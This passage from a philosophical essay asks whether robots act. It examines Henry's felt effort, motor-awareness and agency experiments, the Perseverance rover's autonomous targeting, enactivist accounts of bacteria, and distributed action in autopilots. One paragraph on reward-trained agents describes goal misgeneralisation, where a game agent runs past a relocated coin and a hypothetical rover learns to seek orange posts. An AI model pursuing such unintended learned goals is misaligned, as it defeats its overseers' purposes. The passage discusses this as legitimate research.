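Her concession still does not make the corridor robot an agent, because she held that even the rudimentary stage entails consciousness. But she now excludes the robot for lacking experience rather than I-thoughts. The stories of Johnson and Oedipus and the example of the two computers do not bear on this, since they all concern how one thinks of oneself. In 1981 Baker deliberately set aside the question of whether machines are conscious, to give them the benefit of the doubt. To exclude the robot now, she would have to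 show that it isn't conscious and that nothing can drive to a door intentionally without being conscious.

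## People who act without noticing that they act

Baker ultimately excluded robots because they have no experience. The French philosopher Michel Henry (1922–2002) based his account of action on a similar idea. He held that a person who acts knows her action from within, as effort, while an observer sees only a body moving. If he is right, a movement is an action only if whoever makes it feels themselves making it, so a robot that feels nothing does not act. But people seem to do many things without feeling themselves do them.

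### Effort, and a machine without it

Henry started from Maine de Biran, a French philosopher of the early nineteenth century, who thought that Descartes had made the self too much of a spectator. As Mathias explains in *La Praxis Michel Henry*, Henry replaced Descartes's "I think" with "I can". The argument concerns how we know our own bodies. The philosopher Condillac had imagined a statue that comes to life and discovers its body by running a hand over it and feeling something solid. Biran asked how the statue knows the hand. The statue has to direct the hand before it can explore anything, so it can't have discovered the hand by touch. Henry concluded that we know a movement by making it, without observing it first.

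The argument shows that the statue can move its hand without first finding it by touch, but not that the statue feels anything. A robot's wiring also lets it direct its gripper without first finding it with a camera. Henry therefore also needs Biran's claim that every kind of knowledge requires effort against something that resists.

In *To Grasp Praxis Subjectively*, Radzins (2024) finds that both Henry and Simone Weil use the example of a runner to contrast effort with observation. A spectator can describe the colour of the runner's jacket and the length of her stride, but only the runner feels the cold air in her lungs and her feet hitting the pavement. For Henry, the reality of running lies in what she feels. He also rejected the view that an action is an intention followed by a movement. If she only formed a wish, and impersonal processes in her body then fulfilled it as if by a miracle,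 the action would not really be hers.

In Henry's view, an automatic machine consists entirely of impersonal processes. Suppose a pottery worker lifts hot cups from a belt with tongs, which Henry would count as an extension of her living body. The owner then installs an arm that lifts the cups by itself. Díaz Erbetta and Durán Allimant (2023) write in *Ciencia, técnica y vida en la filosofía de Michel Henry* that Henry thought such machines reduce action to objective displacements and determine what little the workers still have to do. Gschwandtner (2012), in *What About Non-Human Life?*, quotes his description of modern technology as "nature without the human being".

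The arm lacks what Henry called auto-affection, the capacity to feel oneself. He used the word "life" for this capacity, not for metabolism. Díaz Erbetta and Durán Allimant object that he treated modern technology as mere applied science, although craftsmen such as clockmakers built the first automata from practical knowledge. This criticism of his history is fair, but it does not affect his claim about feeling.

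### Corrections that people do not notice

Psychologists have found that people can make skilful movements without noticing them. For *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998), Fourneret and Jeannerod asked thirteen people to draw lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer-projected line instead. On some trials the computer tilted this line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, so people had to steer the other way to keep it pointing straight ahead. At 10 degrees, the hand ends up about 3.5 centimetres to the side after travelling 20 centimetres.

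People made these corrections consistently. But when asked after each trial which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen misjudged the direction. They also did badly in a second session, when they drew a line with their eyes closed to show the direction.

Other researchers have found the same thing in other tasks. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports that people tracking a target did not notice a 20-degree rotation, although it increased their errors and made them change direction. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. Umberto Castiello and colleagues (1991) found that when a target unexpectedly jumped while people were reaching for it, their arms began to correct course about 300 milliseconds before they became aware of the jump, so their awareness could not have started the correction.

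*Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* comes closer to everyday absent-mindedness. Fourteen people walked towards targets in virtual reality while a screen showed their movements, sometimes turned by up to 30 degrees. They accepted about 96 per cent of the undistorted displays as their own walking, and 6 per cent of those turned by 30 degrees. When they also had to count backwards in sevens, they mistook more of the displays turned by 10 and 15 degrees for their own movement. The counting did not change the paths they took, so a distraction can reduce people's awareness of their movements without changing where they go.

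However, people may keep track of more than they report. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick while in a brain scanner. The computer deflected the cursor on 79 per cent of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. After each trial, people said whether they had noticed a deflection and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They detected 67 per cent of the deflections, and they also steered correctly to the target when they noticed no deflection.

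When participants missed a deflection, their average confidence was 3.69, compared with 4.63 when they correctly said there had been none. The further the cursor had strayed, the less sure they were that nothing had happened. They were also cautious about reporting deflections, so when they missed one, they may sometimes have had a faint impression of it that they didn't think worth reporting. Some of the deflections counted as unnoticed in these experiments may therefore have been barely noticed.

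The experiments also fail to refute Henry for a more basic reason. The participants knew that they were drawing, walking or steering, and missed only part of what they were doing. A defender can say that an action as a whole needs felt execution but the small corrections within it do not. To refute this, we need a case where someone performs a whole action without feeling it.

### Mistakes about who is acting

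Henry tied action so closely to the experience of acting that, on his view, people should not be able to feel they are doing something when they are not. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tried to produce this mistake. Each of 51 students shared a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of small objects, stopping every half minute or so. The student heard words through headphones, and on some trials the partner forced the cursor to stop on an object the student had just heard named, such as a swan.

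Students rated each stop from 0 (they had allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it). When they heard the word one or five seconds before the forced stop, their ratings averaged about 60. When they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after, the average was about 45. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that we feel we have caused an event when a matching thought comes just before it and we see no other cause.

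A rating of 60 is hardly a claim to have acted, though this experiment is famous as proof that people claim acts they did not cause. The students also had their hands on the mouse and could not easily tell how much each person was contributing. The experiment shows that a well-timed thought can influence people's judgement about a movement whose source is unclear. Later experimenters found similar effects in other tasks of this kind, but these results do not show that people are often wrong about ordinary actions.

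Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras (2002) looked for a measure that did not require people to judge their own agency. Twelve people watched a fast clock hand and reported when they had pressed a key or when they had heard a tone, which came 250 milliseconds after the press. They placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each occurred alone, so the interval seemed to shrink to 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, they placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed to grow to 308 milliseconds.

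Haggard and his colleagues called the shrinkage intentional binding, and many researchers adopted it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Others have replicated it many times, but they have also produced it without any intention. Marc Buehner (2012) found it when a machine pressed the key. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found that the interval shrank about as much when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. The effect seems to depend largely on taking one event to be the cause of another, so we can't use it to determine whether someone intended a movement or felt herself make it.

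After certain kinds of brain damage, some people have an "anarchic hand", which grasps things and makes complicated movements against their will. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues described a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. Such patients know that the hand is theirs but deny that they are doing what it does, and most of us would agree. This seems to support Henry. But the woman also did not intend the movement and could not stop it at will, and those facts, rather than a missing feeling, may be why it was not her action.

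Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, the belief that someone else is making their movements. A patient might pick up a comb when a doctor asks him to and insist that he had nothing to do with it. Unlike the woman at dinner, he makes the requested movement at the right time and with the right object. If felt execution were necessary for action, he would be right that he had not picked up the comb, and his only mistake would be believing that someone else had. It seems more natural to say that he picked it up but does not experience the action as his own.

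*Agency, Simulation and Self-identification* argues that such mistakes are possible because the brain simulates actions, including ones that never lead to a movement, and we rely on this simulation to recognise actions and work out whose they are. If that is correct, Henry was wrong to think that people know their actions simply by performing them, because the brain first has to attribute the actions to someone.

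### Comparing a prediction with the result

The comparator model describes one way the brain might do this. Suppose a woman lifts a cup. Her brain sends a motor command to the muscles and uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict what she will see and feel if the movement goes as planned. It then compares this prediction with the signals from her eyes, skin and joints. If the two match, she experiences the movement as her own. If they differ greatly, for instance because someone has jogged her elbow, she experiences it as something that happened to her. Many explanations of the sense of agency rely on this model, and *Modulation of Motor Awareness* suggests that our awareness of moving is based on the prediction.

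The same paper cites an experiment by Haggard and Elena Magno that fits this suggestion. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex delayed people's hand movements considerably but had little effect on when they thought they had moved. The model also explains why it is hard to tickle oneself. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues had people stroke one palm by moving a robot with the other hand. The stroking tickled more when the robot delayed it by a fraction of a second, so that it no longer came when the brain predicted it.

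Christopher Frith used the model to explain delusions of control. If a patient's brain fails to predict the results of its own commands, his movements will surprise him even when he meant to make them. It is harder to explain the students who shared a mouse this way, since hearing "swan" doesn't change what the brain predicts about the hand. Many researchers now think that people also use their thoughts and the situation to judge whether they have done something.

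A robot can make the same comparison. Suppose its controller orders the gripper to rise 10 centimetres in the next half second. A program receives a copy of the order and predicts a rise of 10 centimetres. If the joint sensor then measures a rise of 9.8 centimetres, the mismatch of 0.2 is within the program's tolerance of 0.5, so the program records the movement as the robot's own. If someone pushes the arm up and the sensor measures 13 centimetres, the mismatch is 3, so the program records an outside influence and stops the arm. Many robots that work beside people detect collisions similarly, by comparing a motor's expected load with its measured load.

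This is different from comparing the gripper's position with its goal. If the shelf is 30 centimetres up and the gripper has reached 10, exactly as predicted, it is still 20 centimetres from the goal. The arm in the kitchen needed only the distance from the goal, but to tell its own movements from those that others impose on it, a robot also needs the prediction.

The experiments on people help us judge whether such a robot has a sense of agency or only the mechanism behind it. The people Pereira and colleagues tested detected 67 per cent of the deflections, but could have detected only about 42 per cent from the cursor's largest error alone. They must have used other information, perhaps a comparison with what their own commands should have produced. This information also affected their confidence when they said they had noticed nothing. If the brain can compare commands with results without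 our noticing, a robot that makes the same comparison does not thereby give us evidence that it feels anything.

Functionalists can answer that people feel the mismatch when it becomes available for speech, memory and planning, and that an engineer could connect a robot's comparator to similar systems. The experiments do not rule this out. They show only that the comparison alone is not enough to produce the feeling in people, and they leave open whether anything else would produce a feeling in a machine.

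### The driver who remembers nothing of the road

The philosopher David Armstrong described a case that challenges Henry more than the experiments do. A woman drives home from work while planning dinner. When she arrives, she remembers nothing of the last ten minutes, though she stopped at two red lights and made room for a cyclist. It would be strange to deny that she drove the car. If she drove it without feeling herself drive, then acting does not require feeling the action at the time.

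One objection is that she felt it and immediately forgot it, which nobody can rule out in her case. But forgetting is not the most natural explanation of the walking experiment, in which people judged their movements after every trial and were still less accurate when they had to count.

Henry would say that the driver felt herself driving without being aware of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Henry*, he distinguished the self-experience that comes with being alive from self-awareness, and insisted that this invisible experience "is not the unconscious". So she might experience her driving from within even if she would sincerely deny having noticed it.

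This protects Henry from the experiments, because psychologists can only record what people say and do. But if outsiders cannot detect the experience in people, they also cannot establish that a robot lacks it, which was already a difficulty for Gethmann's case against the robot arm. Mathias complains that Henry presents the inner body of effort for readers to accept or reject, without justifying it. He also cites a passage where Henry wrote that there is no effort in the feeling of effort. If so, it is unclear how that feeling could turn a mere displacement into an action.

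A more promising answer is that the driver could become aware of what she is doing, while a robot could not. A Canadian case shows the appeal of this answer. One night in 1987 Kenneth Parks drove more than twenty kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He argued that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. If he was sleepwalking, both he and the absent-minded woman steered a car without noticing it, but we say that she acted and doubt that he did. We can explain the difference by what each could have done. If a passenger had asked where they were going, the woman would have noticed the road and answered, but Parks would have had to wake up first.

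But when the woman becomes aware of her driving, she can now say what she is doing, reconsider it and turn round if she has taken the wrong road. Driving also comes to feel like something to her. The answer supports Henry only if the feeling is what matters, and there is good reason to think that the control matters instead. Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill and touches nothing because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still driving, since he would step in if the car went too fast. His unused ability to brake matters because using it would change what the car does.

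An unused ability to feel the movement makes no such difference unless feeling it helps the driver step in. The woman with the anarchic hand could feel her fingers closing on the fish bones and knew what they were doing. She lacked control, which is enough to explain why the movement was not her action.

A defender can reply that people need awareness to take control, and the tracking experiment gives this some support. When the experimenters removed the rotation halfway through a movement, the 60-degree rotation, which people had noticed, still affected what they did next, while the 20-degree rotation, which they had not noticed, did not. Perhaps people revise how they move only when they notice that something is wrong. Even so, it would not follow that every agent has to take control in this way.

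The simple arm in the kitchen fails the test because nothing in it could interrupt the lift and reconsider whether to continue. But engineers can build a robot that runs a practised routine while another program monitors it. If the cup is unexpectedly heavy or a child comes near, that program stops the routine and a planner considers whether to resume it, put the cup down or do something else. If the defender replies that the robot has not really taken control because it felt nothing, they are only repeating the claim that action requires felt execution, which the driver's ability to become aware was supposed to support.

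The robot and the driver still differ in whose purposes they serve when they interrupt what they are doing. The driver brakes for the cyclist because she does not want to hurt him, whereas the danger to the child may matter only to the robot's engineers. This difference would remain even if the robot felt every movement it made.

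## A Mars rover and a bacterium: whose goals are pursued

The absent-minded driver brakes because she does not want to hurt the cyclist. Perhaps an acting subject is simply someone with purposes of her own. If so, a robot without its own purposes could feel every movement it made and still not act, or act only on behalf of the people whose purposes it served. NASA's Mars rover Perseverance is a better test of this idea than the kitchen arm. Somebody types in every height the arm moves to, whereas the rover's operators usually send it commands only once per Martian day, and its software makes many choices in between.

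### How the rover picks a rock

Perseverance carries an instrument called SuperCam, which fires a laser at a rock a few metres away and analyses the light from the vaporised material. Each shot hits a spot only a millimetre or two across, so the aim has to be good. Scientists on Earth can choose a target only from pictures of the rover's current surroundings, so after a drive, hours of daylight may pass before they have sent their instructions.

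A program called AEGIS now uses these hours. NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* announced the program's first choices. Philosophers would dispute the words "its own" in that title. On 18 May 2022, AEGIS picked two rocks without direction from the mission's scientists, according to NASA's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022). One of them is now named AEGIS_0442B.

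*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rover selects a target. The rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras. The software finds edges and joins them into closed outlines, each of which counts as a possible rock. It measures the size, brightness, shape, distance and orientation of every outline and discards those that are too small, out of the laser's range or at an uncertain distance. Then it ranks the rest and marks the centre of the top-ranked outline so that SuperCam can aim at it. Once, when the camera faced the sun, the program rejected every outline and SuperCam measured nothing.

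People decide where the camera points and which features count. They store their preferences in a "scene profile", which they can change each time they send commands. The usual profile favours light-toned outcrop, which is pale rock still in place where it formed. Over 83 Martian days in 2024, SuperCam examined 112 targets with its laser, 56 chosen by people and 56 by AEGIS. By 11 May 2026, NASA JPL had counted 293 AEGIS targets for Perseverance. One of them gave the first evidence of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system in the crater where the rover landed.

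Another instrument shows that people can set the criteria without choosing the numbers. PIXL scans a patch of rock with X-rays overnight, typically at 2,337 points for ten seconds each. This leaves time for only 45 extra measurements of thirty seconds, and the software has to choose where to make them. As Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, explain, it condenses each spectrum into a list of 22 numbers, ψ, and compares this list with a template, w. It orders an extra measurement if

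(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β

The left-hand side is 1 when both lists have the same proportions, and β is the threshold. For example, with three numbers instead of 22, a template of (0, 3, 4) and a spectrum of (0, 6, 8) give 50/(5 × 10) = 1. A spectrum of (8, 6, 0) gives 18/50 = 0.36, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude it. A program sets the numbers in most of these templates by fitting them to earlier measurements from Mars, but scientists decide which minerals deserve the extra time and how much of a mineral a point must contain.

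The rover also plans most of its own route. In October 2026 it set a record of 45.22 kilometres for driving on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) quotes Mark Maimone of the robotic operations team as saying that it did so "by making its own decisions about the path". People still limit these decisions. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that her team raised the maximum permitted tilt to 24 degrees. Slopes that had been too steep the day before became acceptable, although the rover had no new information about slopes.

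### Derived agency

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich describes sceptics who think a robot has only the agency it derives from its designers, just as a sentence on paper has only the meaning people give it by writing and reading it. On this view, the designers are the original agents. The robot's purpose and function follow from its design specification, so what the rover does is a "mere extension of the roboticist's agency", even when it surprises the roboticist.

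Berkich is more moderate. He notes that mission control gave the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers made maps on the spot, compared possible routes and took one. He calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort", and admits that someone would still have to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

Someone who pursues another person's goal is not always an extension of that person. If a king sends a geologist to look for silver, she is the one who explores the mountains, although the goal is his. But she has her own reasons for going, such as her wages or her curiosity. The sceptic needs to show that the rover has no such reasons, and that all its goals ultimately come from other people.

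In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that AI systems can set sub-goals, such as getting round a boulder, but that these serve higher goals people have set through a research programme. Animals, by contrast, have survival and reproduction as goals, even if they cannot represent them. Popa applies the same argument to imagined artificial organisms that reproduce. Scientists might design them to reproduce because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and their reproduction would then serve the scientists' goal.

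Popa grants machines a minimal agency, which is behaving according to a goal that belongs to others. She mainly wants to keep responsibility with people. If a learning rover falls into a hole, nobody may be able to trace the steps in its software that led there, but the fall defeats the purpose engineers built the rover for, and they have to improve the design. This seems right, but people can be responsible for what a robot does whether or not it acts, so we can't infer from their responsibility whose goal the rover was pursuing.

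So Popa has to rely on her contrast between machines and animals, and sheepdogs are a problem for it. Shepherds have bred them over centuries to circle and stalk sheep without biting. When such a dog rounds up the children at a picnic, we can explain its behaviour only by mentioning what the shepherds wanted. Yet the dog itself wants to round up the children. A goal can therefore originate in human purposes and still be the animal's own.

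People get their goals from elsewhere too. They like sugar because eating it helped their ancestors. A woman may play the violin because her parents made her practise, and may come to love it more than they ever did. Baker's later claim that artifacts are as real as natural objects defeats the argument that artifacts cannot be agents because they are less real. But it does not show that the rover has a goal of its own, since the claim applies equally to a chair.

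The violinist may go on playing after her parents have lost interest, or give it up because she cares more about something else. By contrast, if the scientists replace the rover's profile for pale rocks with one for dark rocks, nothing in the rover still favours the pale ones. This difference shows only how easily people can overwrite the rover's goals. Out of radio contact, the rover would go on using the old profile until it broke down. A brain injury can also change what a person wants overnight, and we don't infer that their earlier wants belonged to someone else.

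### Why it chose the soil

AEGIS sometimes selects a patch of soil, mostly where there is little rock and the few loose stones are small, dark or in shadow. The software outlines some pale ground between the stones and chooses it as the target.

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) says that we can explain why a machine does something by how people programmed it and the surroundings in which it operates. But he distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which she does it. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a consideration on which he acted. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration. Sandis asks whether robots can act on considerations that they take to favour what they do.

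AEGIS counts brightness in a target's favour when it ranks targets. The scientists prefer pale targets only because bedrock on Mars is usually paler than the soil around it. A geologist using the same rule of thumb would drop it on seeing that a pale target was soil. AEGIS has the rule but not the reason for it, so it would still count the soil's brightness in its favour.

This is a limitation of one program. Engineers could add a classifier that distinguishes soil from bedrock, and the software could then treat brightness as evidence of bedrock and ignore it when it had better evidence. Such a rover would be sensitive to the scientists' reason for preferring pale targets. We could still ask, as Anscombe would, why it should look for bedrock. The scientists can answer that they want to know how the crater formed, but the software contains no further reason unless somebody writes one in.

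A new assistant told to collect pale rocks may not know why they are wanted either, but she can say that she collects them because it is her job and she needs the money. These reasons are her own, though they differ from the geologists'. To say that the rover acts for reasons in this sense, we would have to find something that it seeks for itself.

### What sugar is to a bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a nearly straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when its receptors detect more sugar than they did a few seconds earlier. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, and a run lasts two seconds towards the sugar and one second away from it. One run each way takes it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it gains 20 micrometres in three seconds without steering.

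An engineer could build a robot that finds a lamp in much the same way, using a light sensor and a timer. If the bacterium is an agent and this robot is not, the difference must be something other than how they move.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contrasts two views of what counts as an agent. Davidson restricted agency to beings that have language and understand the difference between true and false, which excludes both the robot and the bacterium. Enactivists, who see cognition as something a body does in dealing with its surroundings rather than as computation, include the bacterium. Tomczyk sets out three conditions for agency that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009.

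Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium uses what it takes in to build its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that build it. The rover has a boundary too, but engineers decide what counts as part of the rover. Verma reports that engineers recently turned a processor meant for communicating with the mission's helicopter into part of the rover's navigation system.

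The condition of interactional asymmetry requires a system to be the source of its own activity. A bacterium meets this condition when it swims using energy from its food, but not when it drifts with the current. Perseverance runs on plutonium that engineers loaded before launch and cannot replenish. However, the older rover Opportunity collected its own energy with solar panels, so this condition excludes fewer robots than the other two.

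The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its activity by its own norms. People with Parkinson's disease are individuals, and their tremors originate within them, but they do not perform the tremors, which serve nothing they value. Like Bickhard, enactivists think that an organism's norms follow from the way it maintains itself, so sugar is good for the bacterium. The rover gets its norms from the scene profile.

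The rover seems to have at least one norm that serves itself. Its software blocks any command to fire the laser when the beam would hit the rover, even if the command comes from Earth. Enactivists can answer that engineers wrote this rule to protect their instruments. If the laser burned through a cable, the scientists would lose data, but it is hard to say what the rover would lose.

The difference shows in their mistakes. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. A bacterium that stays near such a chemical starves, which is bad for it whether or not any biologist knows. When AEGIS picks a patch of soil, the choice is a mistake only because the geologists wanted something else.

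Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) object in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that a bacterium follows rules just as a program does, because the bacterium's state and the natural forces acting on it determine everything it does. This objection works against the claim that a rule-following system can have no concerns. Enactivists make a different claim, which is that a bacterium follows its rules to keep itself going.

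Self-maintenance is not enough for agency either, since Bickhard's candle flame maintains itself but is not an agent. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, the ability to respond to threatening conditions before they destroy the system. A bacterium behaves adaptively when it leaves a place where food is running out, whereas a flame does nothing when its wax runs low.

A harder problem for the enactivists is that some bacteria self-destruct when a virus infects them, which stops it from spreading to their neighbours. If a bacterium's norms come from maintaining itself, self-destruction is a breakdown. It makes better sense as a result of natural selection, because the neighbours are often close relatives that carry the same genes. But then at least some of the bacterium's norms come from the history of its lineage. The contrast with the rover is less sharp than it looked, since the rover's norms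 also come from a history outside it.

### Autonomy without a metabolism

Tomczyk points out that the three conditions do not mention being alive. Some enactivists think that patterns of perceiving and moving could sustain themselves much as a metabolism does, which they call sensorimotor autonomy. For example, a skater keeps her balance because she skates often, and she skates often partly because she can keep her balance. If she stops for years, the habit fades. On this view, something can be good or bad for a web of habits, depending on whether it helps them continue.

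Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran have simulated a simple robot with such habits. The program strengthens a pattern of movement whenever the robot repeats it and lets unused patterns fade. A pattern survives only if it keeps returning the robot to situations where the robot will repeat it. The programmers chose the rule for strengthening patterns, but not which habits would form.

This gives the robot something closer to a norm of its own than a scene profile does. Still, a robot might acquire the habit of repeatedly driving into a wall and backing off. The habit would persist, but it would be odd to call the collisions good for the robot. An enactivist can point out that people also have harmful habits. But we call a smoker's habit harmful because of what it does to the rest of her life, and the robot has no wider life that the collisions could harm.

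Tomczyk expects that an autonomous artificial system, if anyone ever creates one, will function exactly like an organism without being biologically alive. Her own examples are people who think with the help of devices, and groups of people. She says these meet the conditions because of their living members, so they do not show that a system without living parts could meet them.

### A robot trained by reward

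Engineers do not have to write down a robot's goals. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

Suppose engineers want a small rover to reach an outcrop in a test yard. They award 10 points for arriving and deduct 1 for every minute. The gravel path takes three minutes and the sandy one six, so a trip over gravel scores 7 points and a trip over sand scores 4. For each path, the program keeps an estimate of the score, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to the actual score after each trip. Two trips over gravel raise its estimate to 3.5 and then 5.25, while two trips over sand raise its estimate to 2 and then 3. From then on, the program sends the rover over gravel because that path has the higher estimate.

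If someone puts a boulder on the gravel path, so that the trip takes eight minutes, this rover needs a few poor trips before it changes its route. A rover that also had a map and could see the boulder would calculate in advance that gravel now scores 2 and sand still scores 4. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks we may reasonably say that they act for reasons if they also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. In Sandis's terms, the boulder would be a consideration against the gravel path, and the rover with the map would avoid the path in the light of it.

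Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* rates systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The rover with the map would score higher than the bacterium on planning and, if Butlin is right, on acting for reasons. The bacterium would probably score higher on autonomy, because nobody has to charge or repair it. Which of them is more of an agent depends on how much each dimension counts.

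Training sometimes produces goals that nobody had, even if, as Popa could say, the points express the engineers' goals whatever the rover learns. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. Similarly, if an orange post had always stood beside the outcrop in the yard, the rover might learn to drive to orange posts, which no engineer wants it to do.

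The engineers' purposes explain why they trained the rover and why they regard the result as a failure. But visiting posts is not the engineers' goal, any more than rounding up children is a shepherd's goal when a sheepdog does it. So the argument from derived agency does not cover every robot. Someone who still denies that the goal belongs to the rover has to say that it belongs to nobody, on the grounds that nothing happens to the rover if it never finds a post.

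The rover never needed even the original reward the way a bacterium needs food. Engineers usually stop awarding points after training, and the rover goes on as before. They could reward it for charging its battery, so that it learned to look for sunny places before it ran down. This would make it more like the bacterium, but a rover with an empty battery stays intact and can be recharged the next spring, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

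### Having a goal and thinking of it as one's own

Even if the enactivists are right that the bacterium pursues goals of its own, it has no I-thoughts. It also lacks practical knowledge, because it cannot answer the question "Why?", and there is little reason to believe that it feels itself swim. It arguably occupies a performer's standpoint in the sense that the sugar is good for it and not for the biologist watching, but this alone does not imply that there is anyone for whom the swimming is "my" action.

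Having goals of one's own is therefore not enough to make something a first-person subject in any of the fuller senses. Whether it is enough for acting is a separate question. Gethmann holds that no animal acts, and he would say the same of the bacterium. Anyone who thinks the bacterium does act cannot deny that a robot acts merely because it lacks I-thoughts or feelings. Semler (2025) goes further in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that even acting for moral reasons does not require consciousness.

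The program Botelho and colleagues wrote is in the opposite position to the bacterium. It starts with no notion of goals and observes its own moves, such as shifting blocks. From these it learns that its behaviour looks like an attempt to get block A on top of block B. It stores this as its goal and records what each move contributed. Botelho and colleagues call the result a "cold" first-person meaning, because the program has the information that something matters to its goal but feels nothing. They also say that a system may describe itself as having goals even though goals do not determine what it does.

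So a program can represent itself as having a goal that it may not have. The bacterium, on the enactivists' account, has goals but cannot represent them. The driver both has a goal and can represent it. She does not want to hurt the cyclist, and she can say so if a passenger asks why she braked.

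## An airliner on autopilot: action without an acting subject

An airliner is descending towards Tenerife. The captain has selected the runway, a controller has cleared the approach, and neither pilot is touching the controls. There are several candidates for who is flying the plane, whereas the example of the absent-minded driver had only one candidate for who was driving.

An antenna beside the runway transmits two overlapping radio beams, one with a 90-hertz tone and the other with a 150-hertz tone. The 90-hertz tone is stronger above the correct path, the 150-hertz tone is stronger below it, and the two are equal on the path. The path usually slopes at 3 degrees, so a plane five kilometres from the touchdown point should be 5,000 × tan 3°, or about 262 metres, above it. If the plane is at 280 metres, the 90-hertz tone is stronger, and the autopilot lowers the nose until the tones are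 equal. Like the arm in the kitchen, the autopilot reduces the difference between a measurement and a target.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer used this flight as an example in 2002, asking who flies the tourists to Tenerife. One can answer that the pilot, the airline or the tour operator does. One can also say that the plane flies the tourists, that the engines fly the plane, or that the autopilot or the radio beam does during the landing. Taken separately, the answers about machines make sense only grammatically, because none of these things could do the job alone. They conclude that the action is distributed. It consists of many activities, from working the controls to booking seats and renting landing slots, and both people and machines carry them out. One can investigate how the work is divided, for example by checking whether the pilot can still interrupt an automatic procedure and whether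 the software can correct a pilot's mistake.

### Changing the question

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer doubt both halves of their discipline's traditional view that people act and machines merely function. People often follow routines, and some machines choose their own way of carrying out a task. The dispute over whether machines can act reminds them of the older one over whether computers can think, which they regard as a quarrel about articles of faith. Turing avoided that quarrel by asking whether an interrogator could tell a computer's written answers from a person's. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer likewise ask when and how people ascribe actions to something, and how the work in a particular case is distributed.

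Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mainly object that both sides settle the matter by definition. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, for example, distinguish actions people carry out the same way each time, such as a salute, from actions whose execution varies with the social situation, such as writing a love letter. They argue that machines can imitate only the first kind. But they also assume that machines "can merely behave", so their conclusion that machines never really act just repeats their assumption. Bruno Latour and Michel Callon make the opposite mistake. Their actor-network theory describes people and things in the same terms, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer suspect that this choice of terms sometimes makes it inevitable to conclude that a thing acts.

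A sociologist who wants to study airports has good reason to change the question. But not everyone who denies that machines act does so by definition; Baker gave arguments, even if they failed. The new question also leaves the old one unanswered. We could know exactly which movements of the elevators came from the autopilot and which from the captain, and still not know whether the autopilot was doing something or something was merely happening in it.

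### Three levels of action

To avoid deciding in advance, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer propose a graded concept of action with three levels. They take the criteria from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who meant them as aspects of a single concept.

At the lowest level, to act is to change what would otherwise have happened. A bank clerk and a cash machine both do this when they count out notes. So do Latour's speed bump, which slows drivers down, and his heavy key fob, which gets hotel guests to hand in their keys.

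The middle level requires that the agent could have acted otherwise. If a customer changes her mind and wants a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can oblige, but the cash machine carries on with its program. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer have in mind both adapting to new circumstances and changing one's own behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. They mention the computer-controlled opponents in the game Counter-Strike, which players could hardly tell from human ones.

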